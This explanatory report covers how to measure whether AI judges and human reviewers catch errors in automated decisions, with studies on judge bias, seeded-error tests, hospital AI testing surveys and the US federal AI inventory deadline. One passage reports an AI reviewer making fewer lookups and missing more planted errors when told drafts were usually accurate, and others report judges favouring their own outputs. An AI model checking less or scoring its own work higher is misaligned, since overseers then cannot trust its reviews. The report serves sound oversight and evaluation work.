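A second model may be much better at recognising correct work than at finding mistakes. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 language models write feedback on 366 faulty programs by school students, and then had the same models judge whether each piece was valid. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models. Labelling the feedback from five of these models took an estimated 200 hours. Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the most invalid feedback, 53.5%, but accepted only 83.8% of the valid feedback.

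Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so overall accuracy was high despite these misses. The table shows three invented judges that each check 1,000 decisions, of which 20 are wrong. Judge B's rates are at the edge of the range Jain and colleagues found.

| | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions caught | 0 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Correct decisions flagged | 0 of 980 | 39 of 980 | 49 of 980 |
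| Agreement with experts | 98.0% | 94.6% | 94.7% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.13 | 0.36 |

Judge A has the highest agreement even though it approves everything. B and C have almost the same agreement, though C catches three times as many errors. Kappa ranks the three sensibly, but a manager can't tell from 0.36 how many claimants the check would protect. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends inspecting the error rates for each class separately, even when a summary score looks good. The first two rows are the ones to record in a register.

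The models in Jain's study date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. AI judges also err in different directions. *UDHRBench* (2026), which tested whether they can recognise human rights violations in chatbot answers, found that Grok, Gemini and Fanar missed violations more often than they raised false alarms, while ChatGPT did the opposite. For Fanar, the ratio of misses to false alarms was at least fourteen to one when its prompt contained no examples.

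A model sometimes misses an error because it didn't check. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 as a reviewer of AI-written drafts, each of which had either no mistake or one planted wrong figure, such as transposed digits or another company's number. The reviewer caught about a third of the errors with one lookup and all of them with nine. It also made more lookups when the researchers correctly told it that errors were more common. In another condition, they told it that the error rate was 3% and that it should treat claims about the track record as unverified. It still made seven fewer lookups, and the share of errors it missed rose by 17.5 percentage points. A reputation for accuracy can apparently make an AI reviewer check less, as it may with a person.

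### Judges and experts who disagree

Developers often defend an AI judge by showing that it agrees with experts as well as the experts agree with each other. This is the right comparison, but what the result means depends on how closely the experts agree. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) compared AI judges with five experts on three scores. The judges' kappas with the experts' combined answer were 0.77, 0.82 and 0.84, all within the range for pairs of experts. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) had an AI judge classify how chatbots respond when a user disagrees with them. On the outcome of the disputed claim, the judge's kappa with an expert was 0.52, and the kappa between two experts was only 0.54.

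Both judges agreed with experts about as much as the experts agreed with one another. But in the second study the experts often disagreed, so a judge's agreement with them is weak evidence that it was right. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites earlier research showing that uncertain labels can make a machine look as good as a human. If experts are split on a case, the "correct" label may depend on who was on the panel, and another expert may match it no more often than a poor judge would.

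*Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) had five people label each turn of a conversation. On a yes-or-no version of the task, the AI judge's agreement with the most common human answer was 0.80 where three or four people chose that answer and 0.755 where only two did. On a finer rating scale, the figures were 0.38 and 0.34. An organisation should therefore report agreement separately for easy and disputed cases, and send disputed ones to a person who can give reasons. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) adds that disagreement between people on contested questions such as hate speech can be informative, and that using an AI judge may hide it.

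AI judges also react to things that shouldn't matter. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) tested eight of them. Swapping the order of two answers changed a small Qwen model's preference in 32% of cases and the stronger MiniMax models' preferences in 12% to 15%. Harmless padding swayed the small model about 55% of the time and the stronger ones about 13%. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), which tested judges that handle both images and text, found that the judges tended to give their own outputs higher scores. Order can't affect a judge that sees one refusal at a time, but length and a preference for its own reasoning still might.

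Changes to the judge's instructions can do even more damage. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) varied the worked examples in the prompt of a judge that graded answers to questions about videos. When most of the examples were acceptances, the judge accepted 86% of answers in one test, 29.5 percentage points more than human reviewers did. Examples that were mostly rejections had no comparable effect. An organisation that adds a few examples of accepted answers to its judge's prompt could therefore lose most of the protection the judge provides, even if the model stays the same. Organisations should stop relying on a measured catch rate once the judge's model or prompt changes.

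Adding more judges helps only if they make different mistakes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* reports error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 within juries made up of the same Qwen model. By the standard formula for correlated samples, five judges with a correlation of 0.95 provide about as much information as 1.04 independent ones. Jain and colleagues found that a majority vote of their 14 judges caught 19.2% of invalid feedback, and that letting any four judges veto an item raised this to only 30.9%.

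### Measuring a catch rate

The usual way to measure a catch rate is to mix known mistakes, called seeded errors, into the checker's normal work. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI review systems. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93, so others caught some errors that the best one missed. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from the paper.

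Omissions are a particular danger in benefit decisions because a refusal that overlooks a letter about rent arrears can read just as well as a correct one. The office should therefore include some omissions among the errors it plants. Litvak didn't measure false alarms and doesn't know how closely the planted errors resemble those in real papers. The office can partly avoid the second problem by planting variations of the six wrong refusals from its audit.

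Suppose the office puts 50 seeded refusals into the caseworkers' queue over several months, taking care that no real claimant's payment depends on them. The caseworkers catch 20, a catch rate of 40%. If they reviewed every decision, the error rate that remained would be:

remaining error rate = error rate × (1 − catch rate) = 2% × 0.6 = 1.2%

Human review would then reduce wrong refusals from 800 to 480 a year, leaving a loss of 720,000 euros. With only 50 seeded errors, the 95% interval for the catch rate is about 26% to 55%, so the error rate after review would be between 0.9% and 1.5%.

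The office's plan is weaker than this, because caseworkers read only 30% of refusals. If they caught 40% of the mistakes in those, they would find 12% of all mistakes, and about 1.8% of decisions would still be wrong. Over the plan's 16 weeks, the office would miss roughly 215 wrongly refused people instead of the 170 it expected. If a fault made one refusal in ten wrong, the office would have a 71% chance of noticing it within three days, instead of 96%.

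Reviewers can miss errors in the closing test too. If they catch every error, 600 clean checks put the upper bound on the error rate at 0.5%. The bound rises to 0.56% if they catch 90% of errors, and to 1.25% if they catch only 40%. Two caseworkers who decide each claim independently should do much better than 40%, but the auditor should seed this test with known errors too.

Reviewers can also change correct decisions into wrong ones. If they do this to 1% of the 39,200 correct decisions, they create 392 new errors. With the 480 they missed, the total is 872 errors, compared with 800 from the model alone. A check that catches 40% of errors can therefore leave an organisation worse off, although a wrong approval doesn't harm a claimant in the way a wrong refusal does. The seeded test should include files with correct decisions to measure how often reviewers wrongly change them.

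Catching an error helps only if someone corrects it. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation for the American food-benefit programme, assumes that an AI system flags 80% of the errors it could detect and that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors it flags, so 64% of detectable errors are corrected. If reviewers corrected 60% of flagged errors, reviewing flagged cases alone would bring 17 jurisdictions to their target, against 21 if they corrected all of them. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn that oversight can create an illusion of control when reviewers are responsible for preventing harm but lack the power to do so. The office should count a seeded error as caught only if the caseworker would have stopped the refusal, not if they would only have left a note in the margin.

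A second model needs the same test before the office relies on it. Correcting the judge's count with a human-checked sample improves only the estimate of the total, but claimants still receive refusal letters when the judge misses errors in their cases. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub et al., 2026) lists 45 questions for documenting AI judges, including what harm a wrong result could cause and how the organisation plans to maintain or retire the judge. One question is whether anyone has tested the judge. The register should also require the raw count, such as "20 of 50 seeded errors caught".

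### When there aren't enough reviewers

Some organisations will say they can't afford human reviewers. Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, told a conference in October 2026 that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" after cuts to staff and contract support. Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*, reports that Rojas wanted AI agents to do the work and report back to staff, but would let them run without a person only with minimal privileges, good risk management and continuous monitoring. At the same event, Ajay Phogat, an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, supported keeping humans in the loop because of the security threat from AI.

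Rojas's remark is one official's view of AI agents in government IT, and it doesn't show how many reviews the department has stopped doing. His conditions also deal mainly with security. Network monitoring can detect an agent opening a database it shouldn't, but not a model misreading someone's income. Still, the staffing problem is real, and if a card lists human review without any hours for it, that control doesn't exist.

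An office with limited hours can read a few files thoroughly or many quickly. At the planned hour per file, the welfare office's caseworkers would find 24% of all wrong refusals if they caught 80% of the errors in the files they read. At 20 minutes per file, they could read about 91% of the files and would find more wrong refusals as long as they caught at least 27% of the errors in them. The office can test both speeds on seeded files in a week or two. If neither speed catches enough errors and the office can't afford more caseworkers, it has to let the model refuse fewer claims.

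## Surveys and audits of how much AI judgement goes unassessed

An organisation can only arrange reviews of AI judgements it knows about, and it has little reason to do so if it believes somebody has already tested the system. The best figures on how many organisations have done such tests come from American hospitals. These figures are a poor guide to insurers, banks or employers, which buy different software under different rules.

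### American hospitals

The American Hospital Association regularly surveys US hospitals about their information technology, asking each chief executive to have whoever knows most about the subject answer. Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota and her colleagues analysed the 2023 answers from 2,425 acute-care hospitals. McDill reports in *New study analyzes hospitals’ use of AI-assisted predictive tools* (2025) that about 65% of the hospitals used predictive models, most often to predict how an inpatient's condition would develop. Of the hospitals with models, 61% had tested them for accuracy on their own data and 44% had tested them for bias.

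Hospitals that used models for billing or outpatient follow-up were less likely to report local tests than those that used them for inpatient risk, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. Nong's team suspected that hospitals wrongly regard administrative uses as safer. Local testing was more common at hospitals that had built their own models, probably because building and testing models take similar skills. About a quarter of the hospitals used only models from their electronic health records supplier.

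*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) compares hospitals' survey answers from 2023 and 2024. The survey asked each hospital what share of its predictive models it had evaluated "using data from your hospital or health system". Hospitals could answer all, most, some, few, none or "don't know". The response rate was 58% in 2023 and 51% in 2024.

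| Hospitals with predictive AI that had | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| tested all or most models for accuracy | 63% | 71% |
| tested some or few for accuracy | 17% | 11% |
| tested all or most for bias | 44% | 57% |
| tested some or few for bias | 29% | 17% |
| evaluated or monitored all or most after launch | not asked | 58% |
| evaluated or monitored some or few after launch | not asked | 20% |

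Nong's 61% is close to the 63% in the first row, so it probably counts hospitals that tested all or most of their models. If we include hospitals that tested only a few, the figure for the same year is 80%.

In 2024, 82% of hospitals reported testing at least a few models for accuracy and 15% answered "don't know", which leaves about 3% that had tested none. When asked about testing for bias, 21% answered "don't know". A hospital may well have a test report that its IT chief has never seen, but a register should treat "don't know" as a gap until someone finds the report.

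The improvement between the two years was also uneven. The share of hospitals that tested all or most models for accuracy rose from 66% to 76% among members of hospital groups, but fell from 44% to 41% among independent hospitals, a drop that may be due to chance.

*Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) used the same 2024 answers but also counted hospitals whose models ran outside the health record. In this wider group, 66% had tested most or all models for accuracy. About a third (32.6%) had not reported testing most of their models for accuracy or bias, or monitoring most of them after launch. Of that third, 28% already used generative AI (which writes text such as clinical notes) within the health record.

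Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, found that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, up from 32% a year earlier. Part of the increase is due to a broader survey question, which in 2025 included tools outside the health record. Within the record, the share was 61%, still nearly double the 2024 figure. In 2025, 45% of hospitals used AI to generate or suggest billing codes, and 30% used it to write requests for an insurer's advance approval. The study had a response rate of 55% and reports no figures on testing.

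The American Hospital Association (2026) now asks separately about tests of generative AI, and its questionnaire lists "usefulness of generated text" as an example of accuracy. But a doctor may find a discharge summary useful even though it leaves out an allergy. A hospital could therefore ask its doctors whether they like the summaries and report that it has tested accuracy, without knowing how often the summaries are wrong.

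### What "evaluated" can mean

The survey question doesn't establish who ran the test, when, or on which version of the model. If a vendor tested its model on the hospital's records before launch in 2021 and nobody has tested it since, the hospital can truthfully answer that it has evaluated the model. A less careful respondent may count a test that the vendor ran on other hospitals' patients. The question about monitoring after launch helps separate old tests from continuing ones, and fewer hospitals could answer yes to it for most of their models.

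The words "or health system" let a small rural hospital count a test done at a large city hospital in the same group. The two hospitals may have very different patients, so such a test can be a case of "tested elsewhere". Counting these tests may also explain part of the difference between group members and independent hospitals.

The percentages are shares of hospitals, and the share of models that nobody has tested can be quite different. Suppose one hospital has two models and has tested both, while another has 40 and has tested 21. Both hospitals belong in the "all or most" row, so that row would show 100%. But 19 of the 42 models, or 45%, would be untested. If the untested models were used for the most patients, the share of patients affected would be higher.

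The hospitals that didn't reply add further uncertainty. If AI users responded at the overall rate of 51%, the 71% for accuracy would fall to about 36% if all the AI users that didn't reply had tested few or none of their models, and rise to 85% if they had all tested most of them. Neither extreme is likely. Chang and colleagues weighted the answers to reflect the national mix of hospitals by size, ownership and region, but hospitals with well-kept records may still have been more willing to reply.

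On balance, the survey probably overstates how common local testing is. It can also miss tests, mainly when respondents don't know about one that a clinical department carried out. A better questionnaire alone can't correct either kind of error, because someone has to ask for the test report and read it.

### Public bodies in the Netherlands and Germany

For *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 organisations for a list of AI systems and interviewed 11 of them in depth, according to slides published by eu-LISA (2024), an EU agency that runs large IT systems. The organisations named 433 systems that they were using or had used. They said they had not weighed the opportunities against the risks for more than half of these.

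That result is now two years old. Dutch News' *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024) reports that only 120 of the 433 systems were in regular use and another 167 were experiments. The unassessed half could in principle consist entirely of experiments and abandoned systems, so the same proportion can't be assumed for the 120 in regular use. A ministry can also assess a system's risks without measuring its errors, so the number of systems with an unknown error rate may have been larger than the number without a risk assessment.

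The organisations rated 30 of their systems as high risk. The Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) warned that the organisations had an incentive to avoid this rating because high-risk systems must meet the strict requirements of the EU's AI Act. An internal register creates the same incentive if a high rating brings an early deadline, which is a good reason to have someone other than the system's owner approve the rating.

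An earlier, smaller study, the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022), examined algorithms directly instead of relying on self-reported lists. It found that six of nine organisations didn't know which staff had access to the algorithm and its data. A questionnaire could easily have missed this, since an organisation that has never checked its access rights may assume they are in order. Nine cases are too few to estimate a national rate.

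Only 5% of the 433 systems appeared in the national Algorithm Register, which the government introduced after officials wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. The register grew from 675 algorithms on 1 January 2025 to 1,000 by the time of a Dutch government letter to parliament that year, and ministries had promised to add their high-risk AI systems by the end of 2025. But in August 2025 the cabinet conceded that progress was still insufficient, according to Privacy-Web's *Kamerbrief met kabinetsreactie op rapportage AI en algoritmerisico's Nederland* (2025). The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority, found that smaller public bodies more often lag behind because they lack the capacity to control new technology. These later findings don't update the 2024 count, because a longer register can contain just as many systems that nobody has assessed.

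*Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato, 2026) checked two public platforms in Germany against a list of what a good national register should contain. One is a voluntary register for the federal administration, which described 115 active AI systems in May 2026. It has fields for data protection impact assessments, but they were empty for every system analysed, with no explanation. It gives each system's risk class but no details of how it was decided. The other platform, which mainly showcases AI research and industrial projects, publishes nothing about risk assessment.

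Peljto and colleagues used only public information, so an empty field may mean that nobody did an assessment, that the law didn't require one, or that the agency didn't publish it. The study is therefore weak evidence of what officials know, though it is good evidence of what citizens can find out. The card avoids this ambiguity by including a field for why evidence is missing. Peljto and colleagues cite a survey of 34 European registers that recommends something similar for public bodies.

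They also cite research by Nieuwenhuizen on the Dutch register, which addresses more directly than most whether keeping a register changes anything. More than half of Dutch municipalities had registered nothing, and only 5% of entries included an assessment of fundamental rights. Watchdogs found the published information of limited use. But filling in an entry made civil servants think about whether the system was justified, its legal basis and how they managed its risks. That is a real benefit, but it does not show that they then tested the system or that fewer citizens suffered from its errors.

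### Why monitoring is difficult

Organisations that want to test their systems after launch face obstacles that a count of missing tests doesn't show. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) collects them. It draws on a review of 87 papers and on three workshops that NIST held in April and May 2025 with about 200 outside experts and specialists from more than ten federal agencies. Two reviewers sorted the participants' remarks by theme.

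Participants and papers described a lack of trusted methods, difficulty hiring people with the right skills, and poor sharing of information about data, model components and incidents. Systems also change quickly, and organisations may have little incentive to look for problems. Some obstacles are technical, such as the difficulty of noticing that a model's performance has drifted or of keeping logs when a system runs across many servers. Practitioners repeatedly asked for more guidance on methods and had not settled who should monitor a system or how often.

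We can't tell from the workshops how many organisations face each obstacle. The participants probably care about monitoring more than most people, and some evaluate AI systems for a living, so they may benefit if others think monitoring is hard. The report also concentrates on generative AI. Still, two of the obstacles fit the hospital results. Independent hospitals test less, which a shortage of staff and money could explain. Hospitals that rely on a vendor's models also test less, and they may have little information about those models.

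### Finding uses that nobody has listed

All these surveys and audits depend on what organisations know about their own use of AI. If a department uses a chatbot to rank grant applications and has told nobody, that use won't appear in survey answers or registers. An organisation can find many such uses by combining purchasing records, computer logs and interviews, because each shows some uses that the others don't.

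The finance department can start by listing every software contract, renewal and card payment from the past two years. AI often arrives as a new feature of a program the organisation already has, so searching the descriptions for "AI" isn't enough. Richwine and colleagues found that 74% of hospitals with predictive AI in 2025 had models from their health-record supplier. The organisation should write to every supplier whose software handles cases about people and ask which functions produce a score, ranking, recommendation or decision, which of them are switched on, and since when. This still misses free tools and anything staff made. About half of the hospitals with AI used some tools they had built themselves.

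Computer logs can reveal some unassessed AI use. Network and login records show which departments connect to outside AI services. If one account sends 300 requests at six o'clock every weekday morning, someone has probably automated a task. The case-management system is even more useful, since it usually records who made each decision. Decisions by an account that belongs to no person, or 80 refusals within a minute, are worth investigating. But logs can't show what a caseworker did with a chatbot's answer, and they don't cover AI use on private phones. Monitoring staff also raises privacy issues, so the organisation should get legal advice first and look at totals for each team before it looks at individuals.

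Interviews can show how staff got from what was on their screens to a decision. Asking caseworkers to go through their last three refusals and explain what they looked at will bring out more than asking "Do you use AI?", because they may think of a risk score as just part of the form. Staff who fear punishment won't mention using a chatbot, so managers should promise not to discipline anyone for past use they report, unless it involved serious misconduct.

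A narrow definition of AI can also leave uses uncounted. Peljto and colleagues point out that the European Commission's guidelines place logistic regression, a common statistical method for producing risk scores, outside the legal definition. A department could therefore leave such a score off its AI list in good faith, even if the score determines who faces a fraud investigation. It is safer to collect every automated score and decision first, then decide which ones belong in the register.

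Comparing two searches gives a rough estimate of how many uses of AI both have missed. Suppose an agency finds 30 uses in its purchasing records and 24 through interviews, with 18 appearing in both. The agency therefore found 60% of the purchased uses (18 of 30) through interviews. If it found 60% of all uses that way, the total is 24 ÷ 0.6 = 40. The two searches together found 36 different uses, so about four are still missing.

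Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. The method assumes that a use with no invoice is as likely to come up in an interview as any other. If staff hide their use of free chatbots, which have no invoices, the true total is higher than 40. The agency should treat the result as a reason to keep looking, especially in departments where one search found several uses and the other found none.

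The agency should then briefly check what role the AI plays in each use. A chatbot that corrects spelling doesn't belong in the register, but one that summarises medical letters might, if caseworkers make decisions from the summary without opening the letter. If nobody knows how often such summaries omit something important, the agency should open an entry that day and write "unknown" in the evidence field. It should repeat the search at least once a year and whenever a major supplier releases a new version, because staff may have started using a previously switched-off feature to refuse claims.

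## The United States federal inventory and its 2026 deadline

American federal agencies must identify their own uses of AI every year and publish most of what they find. By 3 April 2026, they also had to apply a minimum set of safeguards to every use with serious consequences for the public, or stop that use. This is the largest known public record that combines a list of AI systems with questions about how agencies assessed them and a deadline. It is still only an inventory, because it has no field for how often a system is wrong or how many people it affects.

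### What the rules require

The rules come from M-25-21, a memo that the White House budget office (OMB) sent to all agencies on 3 April 2025 to replace the one from 2024. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), as the memo is titled, defines AI as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety.

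Agencies must presume that certain uses of AI are high-impact, including diagnosing patients, deciding benefit claims, detecting fraud in public services, screening job applicants, and translating interviews that directly inform a decision. An official who thinks a presumed use doesn't meet the definition must notify the agency's chief AI officer in writing. A use can be high-impact even if a person approves each decision.

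Each high-impact use needs seven minimum practices.

| Practice | What the agency must do |
|---|---|
| Testing before launch | Test in a way that reflects expected real-world results. If the vendor won't share its model, query the service and study the answers. |
| Impact assessment | Document the purpose, the data, the costs and the possible effects on the public. A colleague who didn't help develop the system reviews the assessment, and whoever accepts the risk signs it. |
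| Monitoring | Look for worse performance and for harm to rights after launch, where feasible. |
| Training | Teach operators to interpret the output and act on it. |
| Human oversight | Provide oversight suited to the use and, where practicable, a fail-safe. |
| Appeals | Give people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate. |
| Feedback | Let users and the public comment, where appropriate. |

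Several of these belong in any good remediation plan, especially the independent reviewer and the signature. The memo doesn't set a closure criterion, though. An agency must have a plan to stop a system that isn't performing "at an appropriate level", but the agency decides what that level is.

OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) turned the practices into nine questions about each deployed high-impact use. Agencies answer eight by choosing from a list, including whether they have tested the system and whether someone independent has reviewed it. For the ninth, they describe the potential impacts. They don't have to report test results.

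An agency can fill in all nine fields and still have an unassessed judgement. For example, if the welfare office had been a federal agency and had tried its model on 30 invented claims before launch, it could have reported that it had tested the model, whatever the result.

### Pilots and waivers

An agency that couldn't meet the practices in time had to "safely discontinue" the AI, with two exceptions.

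Pilots are exempt if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer has certified them. People who encounter the AI should be able to opt in or out when possible, and the agency should still apply the practices where practicable. The exemption is sensible because agencies need to try new tools. But M-25-21 sets no maximum duration or number of people, so an agency could call a system a pilot for years.

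The chief AI officer can also waive one or more practices for a particular system, and can't delegate that decision. The officer must explain in writing, based on a risk assessment of that system in its context, why meeting the requirement would increase risks to safety or rights overall, or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days, recertify it every year, and reassess it if the conditions of use change significantly. OMB told agencies to publish a summary of each waiver by 3 April 2026. If an agency keeps a use secret, it still has to publish how many such uses have waivers and how many practices it waived for each.

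These conditions are strict, but a waiver never has to end. A chief AI officer can renew it every year while nobody works on the missing safeguard. By contrast, the plans of action and milestones that agencies keep for security weaknesses include a fix and a date for it.

Agencies have rarely used waivers so far. The trade news site FedScoop contacted 28 agencies in April 2026 for *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* and found that the Department of Energy was one of the few with a waiver. The waiver covered the independent review of a document-search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The department didn't need it, because it had listed the tool as not high-impact.

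Agencies may have few waivers because they met the requirements, or because they decided that their uses aren't high-impact, which exempts those uses from the requirements. That decision doesn't need to be renewed each year.

### What agencies reported for 2025

The 2025 inventory contains 3,611 AI uses, a 105% increase over 2024, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports a 69% increase. The percentages differ because they are based on different 2024 totals. The 2024 list first had about 1,700 uses and grew to 2,133 as late agencies reported, according to FedScoop.

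Even the lower figure overstates the growth in agencies' use of AI. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that NASA went from 18 uses to 425, which its spokeswoman attributed to changes in reporting. NASA had started to include research and development projects. The rest of the government still added about 1,000 uses.

Brookings counted 445 high-impact uses, or 12.3% of the inventory. More than 85% of the high-impact uses already deployed lacked some required information about safeguards. This includes any use with even one missing answer, so the figure doesn't mean that 85% had no safeguards. It also probably reflects conditions before the deadline better than after it, since agencies had to submit their lists in December and publish them in January.

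The previous year's inventory had 351 uses in the equivalent categories, "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting". Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the two years by agency and name. Of these, 175 kept their flag, 32 lost it and eight gained it. The 32 included nine law-enforcement uses at the Justice Department, some of which help FBI field offices sort threats. For more than half of the 32, the stated reason was that the AI wasn't the principal basis for a decision.

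Brookings calculates that 85% of uses kept the flag, based on 175 that kept it and 32 that did not. The other 144 of the 351 uses flagged in 2024 could not be traced by name, so the true share could be anywhere from 50% to 91%. Every use has an ID, so the budget office could have prevented this problem, but it lets agencies remove the ID column from their public lists.

The definitions changed as well. Brookings describes the 2024 test as covering AI that controlled or significantly influenced an outcome, which is wider than "principal basis". FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact.’* describes the two definitions as relatively similar because both use a principal basis test. Either way, agencies had to reconsider their flags under a new memo, and they may have dropped a flag because the wording changed, because staff now use the tool differently, or because they wanted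 to avoid the extra work.

Agencies also compile these lists themselves, and some offices are unsure what to report. Brookings notes that the figures leave out AI deployed through the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting initiative launched in 2025. The public version of a list can omit much more. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, found 126 active uses of AI at the Internal Revenue Service in June 2025, of which 65 were too sensitive to publish or were exempt research projects. In an earlier review, GAO recommended that fifteen agencies add required information to their inventories and align the data with the guidance.

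### Agency by agency in April

Agencies responded to the deadline in very different ways. The table draws on their updated inventories and their statements, as FedScoop reported them.

| Agency | What it did | What was still missing or unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Filled in the nine fields for 90 deployed uses. Moved four others back to pre-deployment or retired them. | The test results |
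| Labor | Listed one high-impact use and said it had paused or discontinued any that fell short. | Which uses it had stopped, since its earlier list gave no risk levels |
| NASA | Said it had removed uses that fell short and that its one high-impact use had proper guardrails. | An independent review of that use, and finished monitoring protocols |
| State | Retired one high-impact pilot. | Information about appeals for its two other high-impact uses |
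| Energy | Reclassified its two deployed high-impact uses as not high-impact. | Any response to questions about the change |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Reclassified a records-management system as not high-impact. | Some of the requirements for its one deployed high-impact use |
| General Services Administration | Published its inventory late and said it had not had to end any use. | Any risk levels |

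The departments of Transportation, Commerce, Justice, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services had neither answered FedScoop nor published an update.

Veterans Affairs did the most work. Its 90 uses include AI that helps doctors review colonoscopies and breast exams, where a missed finding can do serious harm. If Brookings used the department's earlier list, which lacked these fields, the update alone would have considerably lowered the share of incomplete entries across the government.

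Reclassification can also be correct. The two uses at the Department of Energy were Copilot Studio and Copilot for Microsoft 365, general office tools at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. They may never have been the principal basis for a decision about anyone's rights or safety, but a reader would need to know what the laboratory's staff used them for to judge that.

### Homeland Security's update in July

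The Department of Homeland Security has more than 50 high-impact AI uses and published its updated inventory three months late. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* compared the update with the January version and found changes that the department often did not explain.

Customs and Border Protection had listed a mobile identity tool for travellers as high-impact and filled in the safeguard fields. In July it reclassified the tool as "presumed high-impact but determined not", gave no reason in the inventory, and erased the answers. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, called this perhaps the most troubling entry in the update. The erased answers would have helped anyone trying to judge whether the new label was right.

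Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) moved a tool that captures and analyses licence plates back to pilot status, and the inventory contains no reason for the change. The department had earlier reported that the tool became operational in September 2025. The tool's safeguard fields were all marked "in-progress" in January and were empty in July. Under M-25-21, ICE should have stopped using an operational tool without the minimum practices in April unless it had a waiver. As a pilot, the tool could continue if it met the conditions on scale and duration.

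Some changes made the record more accurate. The department explained that it had downgraded a visa database that uses facial recognition because officers use it as an advanced search and its output isn't a principal basis for any decision. ICE disclosed that a translation tool for immigration interviews, listed in January as not yet deployed, had been running since June 2025. The entry described the tool's risks and safeguards, but the public learned a year late that the tool was in use.

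TSA, the airport security agency, reclassified its "Answer Engine" screening tool as high-impact and reported on its safeguards. It marked the appeal process as not applicable, although Bowman pointed out that a mistake could stop someone from travelling or lead to their detention.

### Four ways an open entry can disappear

An agency can shorten its list of high-impact uses with missing safeguards by assessing a use, retiring it, reclassifying it or deleting its entry. If the agency reports only how many entries remain, all four look like progress.

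| What the agency did | Example | Effect on the people concerned | What a reader needs to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessed the use | 90 deployed uses at Veterans Affairs | Better protection, if the safeguards work | Test reports |
| Retired it | ICE's "Hurricane Score" | The AI no longer judges them, but its replacement may be better or worse | The date it stopped and what replaced it |
| Reclassified it | The travellers' identity tool | None from the new label | The reason, and how staff use the output |
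| Deleted it | TSA's "AskTSA" assistant | Unknown | The earlier list and a reason for the deletion |

Relabelling a deployed use as a pilot should be grouped with reclassification, because the new label alone removes the duty to have the safeguards. Moving a use to pre-deployment can protect people if the agency has actually stopped using the tool.

About 9% of the uses in the 2025 inventory were listed as retired, according to FedScoop. ICE retired the Hurricane Score, which it had used since February 2019 to rate noncitizens from one to five on how likely they were to abscond while their cases were pending. The inventory doesn't show whether the deadline had anything to do with that decision. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings guessed that the score hadn't helped. ICE also retired a CV screening tool that it had first deployed only in January 2026.

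OMB requires agencies to list a retired use as retired in the next year's inventory, but they may remove an entry that no longer meets the criteria for inclusion. AskTSA, which sorted customers' questions and summarised their concerns for staff, may have qualified for removal. The department gave no reason, so outsiders cannot tell whether it did.

Suppose a department has 20 deployed high-impact uses, and eight have complete safeguards. It reclassifies six of the incomplete ones, retires two and deletes two. Eight of the remaining ten uses are complete, so the compliance rate has risen from 40% to 80% without any new assessments. A register should therefore report how many entries left by each route, along with the compliance rate.

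The public record can show how agencies responded to the deadline, but not whether the deadline protected anyone. It includes no measure of harm for any of the four routes, so it doesn't show how many wrong decisions a retired tool had made or whether patients at Veterans Affairs have been safer since April.

### The "principal basis" loophole

The consolidated inventory lists 110 uses that agencies presumed to be high-impact but then decided were not. Many of these decisions depended on whether the AI was a principal basis for what the agency did.

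The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) lists nearly 450 AI uses, more than any other agency, and classifies only two as high-impact, neither of which has been deployed. FedScoop compared this with Homeland Security, which classifies 23% of its uses as high-impact, Justice (36%) and Veterans Affairs (59%). It found no proof that HHS had misclassified anything, and much of the difference could come from what each agency uses AI for. But the definition of high-impact AI includes effects on human health and safety, and HHS flagged fewer uses than in 2024 even though its list had grown substantially.

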